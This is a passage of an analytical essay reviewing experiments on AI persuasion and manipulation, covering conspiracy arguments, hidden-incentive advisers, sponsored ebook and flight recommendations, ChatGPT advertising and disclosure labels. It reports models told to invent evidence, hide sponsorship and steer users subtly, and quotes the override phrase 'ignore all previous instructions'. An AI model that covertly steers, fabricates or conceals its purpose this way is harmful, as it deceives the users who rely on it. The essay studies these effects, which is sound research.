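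This result probably differs from that of the British experiments, in which falsehoods seemed to contribute little, because the topics were different. An honest advocate can find plenty of true things to say for or against building more houses, but would soon run out when arguing that the moon landing was faked. If so, an accuracy rule would be most effective where the conclusion is false, which is also where people most need one.

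GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, behaved as if it already had such a rule. Although the researchers told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and participants' belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly complied. So companies can build capable models that resist this kind of instruction, but they don't do so by default.

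Participants who had heard the case for a theory also received a correction before they left. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Then a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole conversation and the original instructions, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the study can't show how much of the drop came from the notice, which was about the conversation as a whole, and how much came from the rebuttal of its content. Outside an experiment, a misled user would rarely get either, because nobody would know that she needed one.

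In the last study, participants also wrote social media posts about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much smaller effects on posting, even when they had changed what people believed. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, though no one in the study published any of these posts.

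### What an accuracy rule would leave alone

These results make the best experimental case for addressing manipulation by changing what assistants say. The accuracy instruction was only a few lines long and reduced honest persuasion by almost nothing. Inspectors could also check answers in bulk, since software's ratings of individual claims now agree reasonably well with those of professional fact-checkers.

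Someone other than the deployer has to impose a rule of this kind. In the experiment, the accuracy instruction was in the system prompt, and a deployer who wanted to mislead people would leave it out. GPT-5.2 is the more useful precedent because it still resisted when the system prompt told it to mislead. The company that trains a model is therefore better placed to apply the rule than the company that deploys it, and it would make sense for a regulator who wanted accurate assistants to start with the companies that train them.

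The larger gap in the accuracy instruction is that true statements can mislead. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when given the instruction. In the quarter of that study's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might list every odd detail of an official account and leave out the ordinary explanations. A reader who believed every sentence would then have a less accurate view of what happened, even though each sentence would pass a fact-check.

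Case (b), in which the assistant recommends Alder and never mentions floods, works in the same way. But a company with a decent policy, unlike someone arguing that the moon landing was faked, can make plenty of true points in favor of the policy. A rule requiring each claim to be accurate would therefore probably weaken the assistant's pitch in (b) less than it weakened the case for conspiracy theories. Only a rule that also required completeness would prohibit leaving out floods. Such a rule is workable for insurance, where the policy document settles what is excluded. For political questions, someone would have to decide which overall impressions are false, which again raises Scanlon's worry about giving officials that power.

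### A hidden incentive, with and without tactics

If true statements can mislead when someone selects them to serve a goal, the goal may be the real problem. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

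The assistant had three versions. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden incentive, points for steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. The researchers counted how often users switched to a harmful option from either the good option or another harmful one.

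| Type of decision | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases.) The hidden incentive had a large effect, and the list of tactics seems to have added nothing. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the main danger is hidden objectives rather than sophisticated technique, which would favour the channel view.

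The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion, partly because the second assistant already had manipulative techniques to draw on. It had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality weaknesses before each reply, and GPT-4o's training data presumably covered flattery and guilt. The comparison shows the effect of giving a list of manipulative techniques to a model that can already manipulate people, so it can't show what a model with a hidden goal and no such techniques would achieve.

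The sample is also too small to establish that two versions are equally effective. Each group had between 37 and 41 people, who made three decisions each. Even if all the decisions are treated as independent, which overstates the evidence, the margin of error on the difference between the last two columns is about 13 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a ten-point effect in either direction. The ratings show no clear direction either, since the shifts with the tactics were somewhat larger for purchases and smaller for emotional problems.

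The gap between the neutral assistant and the other two is far too big to be chance. The researchers gave the model a goal, and it wrote the misleading arguments itself, so a deployer who wants to steer its customers does not need to know anything about psychology. But the goal affected the participants only through what the assistant said, so a defender of the content view can attribute all of the harm to those words. The study can't separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the text, because both changed together.

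Most participants noticed nothing wrong. Among people deciding on purchases, 87% of those with the second assistant and 79% of those with the third called it helpful. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13% and 29%, respectively, mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. The tactics may have made the steering easier to spot, though this difference, too, could be due to chance.

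### What the designs hold fixed

In all these experiments, researchers assigned people to a conversation and chose the topic, except when participants named their own conspiracy theory. The results therefore can't show how often assistants change minds when people decide for themselves whether to open a chat, what to ask and when to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a long, fact-filled political discussion without being paid. An eight-week field experiment gives a better idea of what happens in ordinary use.

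Because these experiments fix the topic, they also cannot detect influence that comes from choosing the subject. In case (e), where the assistant raises insurance during a storm, the complaint is entirely about that choice. The studies also did not vary placement or compare people who knew the assistant's instructions with people who did not. They can show that the number and accuracy of claims matter, but not that these matter more than the channel, because they did not vary most aspects of the channel.

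The outcome was usually a rating people gave minutes after the conversation, and no one in these studies bought a policy or cast a vote. The donations to Save the Children are a small exception to the use of ratings, because people risked very little by giving away part of an unexpected pound.

The first conspiracy study also shows why measuring persuasion is not the same as measuring manipulation. The model that argued for the theories, nearly all of which were false, invented evidence, while the model that argued against them mostly told the truth, yet both changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. Of these studies, only the one by Sabour and colleagues included a harmful option and a hidden aim from the start, so it comes closest to testing manipulation, but it is also by far the smallest.

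## Experiments that change what the assistant selects and promotes

An AI assistant can promote a product by displaying it prominently or by talking it up. If it does both at once, a rise in sales doesn't show which of them worked. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the two separately by comparing ordinary paid placement with assistants instructed to sell.

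### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book after the study. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored. No publisher had paid, and because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others and suited people's requests equally well. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

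Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

- *Search placement*: an ordinary search box returned pages of ten books, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- *Chat placement*: an assistant found five books for each request and showed them in a row that the participant could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, and every book kept its original catalogue description.
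- *Chat persuasion*: the assistant wrote its own description of each book. Its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored one and never to mention the sponsorship.
- *Labelled persuasion*: the assistant again had instructions to persuade, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- *Concealed persuasion*: the assistant had to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice, and to keep its descriptions to similar lengths.

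The chat versions ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which did not differ significantly in how well they steered people. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar once they knew about the sponsorship.

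| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score | Change in keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 |

Placement alone had little effect. The result for search could be due to chance. Placement in chat beat the 20% baseline by almost 7 points, more than chance would explain, but was not reliably better than placement in search. Telling the assistant to persuade added another 34 points.

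A gain of 7 points would still interest a company with millions of customers, and the experiment was a fairly gentle test of the channel. Participants saw only five books at a time and could easily look at them all. Sponsorship also did not affect which five appeared, because the software found the closest matches to the request and then marked one of them. In case (c), Alder buys first place in a list that still includes Birch. A sponsor who could keep Birch off the list would have much more influence, but Salvi and colleagues did not test this.

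Few people noticed the bias. In the two placement versions, about 11% reported it, but they were not much better than chance at saying which books had benefited, so many were probably guessing. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is not significantly different from the placement versions. People who reported bias under ordinary chat persuasion usually had good grounds, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

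The name "concealed persuasion" is a little misleading, because the assistant in ordinary chat persuasion was also told to hide the sponsorship. The drop from 61.2% to 40.7% therefore came from making the persuasion subtler, and a deployer who feared exposure might accept that drop.

The results for labels are uncertain. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but their margin of error runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4. They also recruited the labelled group separately, two weeks after the first study ended. Only 40% of that group reported noticing bias, but the other 60% may still have seen the labels, because participants were asked whether they had noticed "any bias" and some may not count openly labelled promotion as bias. Still, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book after a warning, so labels of this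 kind clearly left most of the effect intact.

### How the assistants sold the books

Salvi and colleagues also looked for eleven sales techniques in the 1,207 conversations with persuading assistants. Three language models labelled each description, and a technique counted as present only if all three agreed.

In ordinary chat persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Claims that a book matched the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Demonstrably false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points. Claims of critical acclaim or cultural importance that nobody could verify from the catalogue were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Some of these may have been true, since a model's training data can include critics' praise for a book.

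In the techniques most closely associated with success, the assistants added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books, or described them so flatly that the descriptions gave no reason to read them. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. The assistant in case (b) hides a fault in the sponsored product, whereas these assistants more often left out the merits of its rivals. An accuracy rule would miss this form of selection too.

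The association isn't proof that these techniques caused the choices, because the models decided when to use them. A reader who already liked the sound of the sponsored book, for example, might have led the assistant to say less about the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that political assistants were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, and that personalisation helped little. In the bookshop, by contrast, appeals to the reader's own tastes were associated with success, and the sponsored descriptions used less analytical language than the others. This difference is not very surprising, since people's tastes in novels vary, while a statistic about housing is the same for everyone.

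### The words and the instruction behind them

Moving a book to the front changed few decisions, while changing its description changed many, which seems to favour the content view. To protect these customers, a regulator would apparently do better to examine what assistants say about products than the order in which they list them.

But the system prompt caused the slant in the descriptions. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so nothing about the books themselves could explain why the assistants were enthusiastic about one in five and lukewarm about the rest. Although the slant reached customers through the assistants' words, someone who thinks the fault lies in the purpose can say the experiment shows how much damage a few lines in a system prompt can do when a capable model is free to work out the details.

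Choice rates can't show whether the wrong lies in what an assistant says or in how it directs attention, because people can respond only to what they see. Researchers who measure only choices will therefore attribute the whole effect to the assistant's words, even if the hidden sponsor is what people would object to.

The experiment also has no version of case (d), in which the assistant has a sponsor but writes what an impartial adviser might have written. Every assistant that was told to persuade was also told to make the sponsored books sound better. The results therefore show that a sponsor's purpose takes effect through slanted wording, but leave open whether that purpose wrongs anyone when the wording is fair.

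The two views are closer on remedies than they might seem. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, having outsiders audit system prompts, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. The limit on techniques is a rule about content, but enforcing it would take the same evidence as finding a hidden instruction, because an honest assistant can also be more enthusiastic about one book than another.

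### What people did once they knew

At the end of the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let them choose again. This comes fairly close to testing whether they endorsed the selection on reflection.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion version. The fall looks small partly because most people had already taken the dollar. In the version with ordinary chat persuasion, about 152 of the 404 participants had kept their book. Of these, 26 (about one in six) now gave it up, while 5 people switched the other way. After an ordinary search, 10 of about 133 gave up their book.

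Salvi and colleagues think the assistants produced "genuine conviction", because people kept their books about as often as those who had faced no persuasion, and most still kept them after learning the truth. That reading is generous, since 62% of participants in the ordinary chat persuasion version preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The proportions were similar in the other versions, so persuasion doesn't seem to have made people value their choice less. But an assistant that can steer someone between five novels she would trade for a dollar might be less able to sway a decision she cares about, such as how to insure her house.

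The choice also tests only part of what endorsement involves. Participants could not exchange their book for the one an impartial assistant would have recommended. Keeping the book shows that it was worth more than a dollar to a participant, which is a judgment about the outcome. She might still resent the way the assistant had treated her, and the researchers would have had to ask her whether she accepted the process.

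The most relevant result for the channel view comes from chat placement, where every book had its original description. About 122 people had kept their book, and 14 of them gave it up after the debriefing. Only one person switched the other way. They had read nothing slanted, so they were presumably reacting to the hidden sponsorship. A defender of the content view could reply that some of them had taken first place to mean "best match" and had just learned it didn't. The numbers are also small. The fall after the debriefing was 2 points larger than after an ordinary search, but that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people expect more of an assistant than of a search engine.

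The labelled group's reaction is harder to explain, because its members had known about the promotion all along but still gave up their books almost as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label marks a product as sponsored without helping people see that the assistant's arguments are a sales pitch. Some participants may instead have been responding to the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Either way, seeing a label doesn't mean that someone accepts everything the sponsor did.

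### Slanted summaries without a sponsor

The shopping assistants favoured certain books because they were instructed to, but a model's choice of facts can also favour one side without any instruction. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,912 Americans who read short accounts of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 student protest movement that demanded courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities.

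Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had instructions to write as a historian and teacher, or to take a liberal or a conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

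| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, even though the researchers had given the model no political aim for the default. If the slant came from training, as Shu and colleagues think, it may be a side effect that no one intended. Noggle's early account would then not count it as manipulation, although a reader whose opinion has shifted is in much the same position whether or not anyone intended the shift.

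However, the evidence of an effect is weaker for the default summary than for the slanted ones. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect within these groups. The liberal summary moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative one had a significant effect only on conservatives.

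The experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same strike can lead readers to different views about strikes. It can't show whether the cause was the facts the model included or the way it described them, since both varied together. A difference from Wikipedia also doesn't show which account was fairer, since Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to decide what to leave out too.

The experiment covered only two events, but in additional tests GPT-4o also tended to write liberal summaries of other events, including anti-union protests, and did so without the instruction to act as a historian. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, includes the comment that the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but participants read two summaries and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment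 can't show whether small shifts add up or fade.

Summaries can mislead about other people's opinions too. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 participants simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. When the summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, participants moved further towards the majority than when they had only read the comments. When it described the arguments in prose, participants thought polarised discussions were more balanced than they were, and they changed their minds less. The choice of format therefore affects whether readers follow the majority, even if the designer thinks of it as a question of layout.

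### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

An assistant that completes people's sentences can influence them without appearing to give advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. They argued for that side more often in their posts and favoured it more in a later survey.

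In two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found similar shifts on several other social issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the effect either. This suggests that how the suggestions reached people also mattered, perhaps because a phrase offered mid-sentence becomes part of what the writer has said, and she then sticks to it.

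If that explanation is right, these experiments support the channel view in a way that the bookshop does not. Someone reading the same argument in a newspaper column would have known that another person wrote it. With a writing assistant, she sees it while she is still working out what she thinks, which is the stage that worries Cheong. But a biased suggestion is also slanted text, and a balanced assistant that interrupted just as often would presumably not have pushed people in one direction.

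### Asking for a comparison table

Users might be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a study by Wu and colleagues in which language models worked for a flight-booking site with sponsorship agreements. In the main test, a simulated customer wanted to fly to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored flight with a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The system prompt mildly encouraged it to favour the sponsor.

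Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the expensive flight, averaged over ten open models and over two older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o).

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
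| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request for a table also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well by itself. Most of the benefit probably came from the customer telling the model exactly how to decide, which left it little room to favour anyone.

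That works for two similar flights. It would work badly for home insurance, because Alder is cheaper than Birch and a user who asked for the cheapest acceptable policy might end up without flood cover. A table that listed exclusions could help her, but the assistant would still choose the columns. If it compared price, speed of payment and customer ratings, the result would be case (b) presented as a table. To get a column on flood cover, she would have to know to ask about it.

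A more determined deployer could also tell its assistant to resist such requests. The sponsorship cue in Maier and colleagues' tests was mild, whereas Salvi and colleagues' system prompts told their assistants to refuse any request to "ignore all previous instructions". No people took part in Maier and colleagues' tests, so the results show how models respond to a well-chosen sentence but not how many customers would think to write it.

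Two of their other tests suggest that the people who most need protection would be the least likely to get it by asking for a neutral comparison. When the customer had already named the unsponsored airline she wanted, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in about 70% of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. When a user described being in financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, both OpenAI models did so every time and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials. Someone in financial distress is unlikely to ask for a neutral comparison.

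Deployers can also reduce sponsored recommendations, but in these tests they did so less effectively than customers. A system prompt instruction to serve only the customer's interests lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table lowered it to zero. If the deployer's purpose were the whole problem, correcting that purpose should work at least as well as a customer's request. The instruction probably did less because "serve the customer" leaves the model to work out what that means, whereas "pick the cheapest" does not.

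### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI presents its advertising as placement without persuasion. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026), OpenAI says advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. The closest of the five bookshop versions is chat placement, in which the sponsored book had a good position but the assistant did nothing to sell it. OpenAI's design keeps advertising further from the advice than that version did, because a ChatGPT ad is labelled and comes after the answer, while the sponsored book was an unlabelled item in the assistant's own list of recommendations.

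The result for chat placement is therefore mildly reassuring about these ads, provided that the separation works as OpenAI describes it. But the bookshop's sponsored items were random, whereas OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to her past chats and previous responses to ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads, although the ad system runs separately from the one that writes the replies. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the system holds auctions. So what the user tells the assistant helps determine which ads she sees, even though the advertiser has no part in the answer.

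This makes timing important, as in case (e), where the assistant brings up insurance during a storm. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* reports that OpenAI has safeguards meant to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable moments. None of the experiments on shopping or flights varied the user's state of mind, so we can't tell from them how much such safeguards matter. The same article describes a new format in which labelled ads appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, separate from the image.

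Two planned checks on ChatGPT's ads won't show whether its answers are independent of them. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two advertising-measurement firms working with OpenAI, will assess for advertisers whether the ads appear in suitable places. From January, the EU will require a public archive of the ads, which Infobae says must include each advertiser and how it targeted people. The archive will not contain the answers that appeared above the ads. A better test would use the free plan's ad-free option to ask the same questions from many accounts with and without ads, and check whether advertisers' products appear more often in the answers when ads are on. This test would still miss a bias that OpenAI had built into the answers for everyone.

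OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced Sponsored Agents, which are different because the sponsoring business presumably wants its agent to sell. The nearest comparison, though inexact, is labelled persuasion, in which 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book. Someone who has clicked an ad knows that the whole conversation is sponsored, which may make her more cautious than the bookshop participants, who saw labels on one recommendation in five from what otherwise looked like a general assistant. But if she is comparing Alder with Birch and the agent belongs to Alder, the separation between ads and answers no longer protects her, because the agent's answers are themselves advertising.

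## Experiments that tell users the assistant's purpose

Customers in the bookshop who knew the assistant would promote some books, and could see which ones, still chose a promoted book more than half the time. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave people more information by showing them the assistant's actual instructions, and the assistant lost about half its influence.

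### One chatbot, three disclosures

In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and rated it again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They told the model to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, using the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

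A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card with an "AI generated" label before the chat and a similar banner throughout it. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. This disclosure gave the position the chatbot would argue for and its method, and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which version a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

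The table shows how far opinion moved, how many people disagreed in the chat (with phrases such as "not convinced"), and the share of the chatbot's claims that fact-checking software rated accurate.

| What participants saw | Change in opinion, in points | Openly disagreed | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 7.1% | 96.3% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 95.6% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 15.5% | 95.2% |

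An ordinary statistical test can't establish that the AI label had no effect, because the study may be too small to detect one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided that an effect on persuasion of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The test ruled out an effect of that size or larger in both directions. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about two points.

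The limit of 3.7 points was rather generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's whole effect. But the data would also have passed with a limit of 2.1 points, so the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect.

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points compared with either of the other versions. The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies, but the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely.

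No group in this experiment had a conversation about an unrelated topic, so part of the 12.6 points could come from answering the same questions twice. That would affect all three groups equally and would not change the difference between them. A more serious concern is that people who had just read that a chatbot was trying to change their opinion may not have wanted to admit that it had succeeded.

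The intent disclosure also revealed the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Even without any disclosure, people tended to agree that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, with an average of about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The disclosure raised this by only about 0.6, so the details may have mattered more than simply learning that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of argument, and they chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade. However, the disclosure had a similar effect for the less persuadable half of those policies.

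### Why the AI label added so little

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their label on what Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires of chatbots. They suggest that it failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a label can also fail when it gives readers new information. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant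 difference. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so most readers of the AI label learned something they would not have assumed. Nearly all of them believed it. Yet the label's estimated effect, compared with no label, was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it. The researchers introduced the model as an AI to some people and as an "expert" to others. Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. This comparison is weakened by the fact that only 45% of the people who expected an expert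 clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

The persuader's identity does sometimes matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theories fell by 13.8 points among people who believed they were debating a human and by 7.9 points among people who knew it was an AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the remaining group more trusting, though those excluded had held the theories about as firmly. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as less neutral changed their minds less. So an AI label may weaken persuasion when people take it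 as a sign of bias.

In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts also reduced belief in what an AI-generated image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence that something happened and a generated picture isn't. Whether an argument is sound depends much less on where it came from. A reader can judge the case for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but it would help to know whether the writer set out to give only one side.

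### A warning about assistants in general

A warning can work without describing the particular assistant someone is using. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their view. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. The reduction was only about two points, because unwarned participants' views moved less than in the British study.

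In the second experiment, another group read the general warning and also learned which answer the AI was instructed to argue for. If people needed to know the specific purpose, this detail should have protected them better. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, which was not a detectable difference. With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, much of the effect of disclosing intent may come from putting people on their guard, whatever the details.

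That would make a general warning attractive, because nobody would have to find out what each deployer had instructed its assistant to do. The drawback is that the same warning would appear above the answers of an impartial assistant. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in AI overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But a rating of AI in general doesn't measure how much weight people would give an honest answer with a warning above it, and every assistant in these experiments was instructed to persuade.

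### Pointing out tactics during the chat

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. For example, the model might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

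Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's goal in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the interface. This is a larger reduction than in the other disclosure experiments, but the interface combined several kinds of help that the experiment did not test separately. Highlighting a phrase that plays on guilt helps users judge the content, while naming the hidden aim tells them about the channel.

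The interface also relied on information that ordinary users would lack. Smith and colleagues made the model choose its tactic and aim before it wrote each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's judgments hardly matched theirs. This supports Klenk's doubt that a program could reliably recognise manipulation from words. An interface like this would probably need access to the assistant's instructions or reasoning, which a deployer who wanted to hide manipulation would not provide.

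People who used the interface still disputed the substance of the model's advice more often (28% of their messages) than they confronted its motives (fewer than 5%). In about 40% of their messages, they did not resist at all. This may lend some support to the content view, because it suggests that knowing about a hidden purpose helps people partly by prompting them to recheck the text for faults.

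### Why the bookshop's label did less

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the bookshop's label and the intent disclosure. The intent disclosure removed half of the assistant's effect, while the largest reduction consistent with the bookshop data is little more than a third.

As Salvi and colleagues suggested, customers may not have connected the label on a book with bias in the assistant. This fits the political experiments, where the warnings that worked all concerned the assistant's arguments. But customers may instead have stopped noticing the word "Sponsored" after seeing it beside so many search results. It may also be harder to argue with a claim that you would enjoy a novel than with a claim about housing policy. Or people in the political chats may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the goal. There was no such order in the labelled bookshop, which promoted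 its books openly.

None of these studies tested any of these explanations. Researchers could test them by showing some bookshop customers the assistant's sales instructions instead of the label and, in only half of the cases, ordering the assistant to conceal the sponsorship.

### Did the arguments deserve the weight they lost?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued in much the same way whichever disclosure people saw. It made about two checkable claims per message in every group, and nearly all of them were accurate. The conversations varied because the chatbot responded to what each person wrote, but people were assigned to the groups at random, so the disclosure caused the difference in persuasion. If people shifted their views half as far after reading about the chatbot's purpose, about half of its arguments' persuasive effect depended on people not knowing that purpose, or at least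 not having it in mind.

This is more direct evidence for the channel view than anything in the bookshop, because an accuracy rule would have left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

Users can reasonably give the same words less weight after learning the assistant's purpose, because the purpose affects what an omission means. Suppose that half of all cheap insurance policies have a serious exclusion, and that an impartial assistant mentions it nine times out of ten. If the assistant recommends a policy without mentioning an exclusion, the chance that the policy has one falls from 50% to about 9%. But if the assistant has instructions to sell the policy and never mentions exclusions, the user learns nothing from its silence, and the chance is still 50%. The user should therefore be much more worried in the second case, even if the assistant gives the same accurate answer in both.

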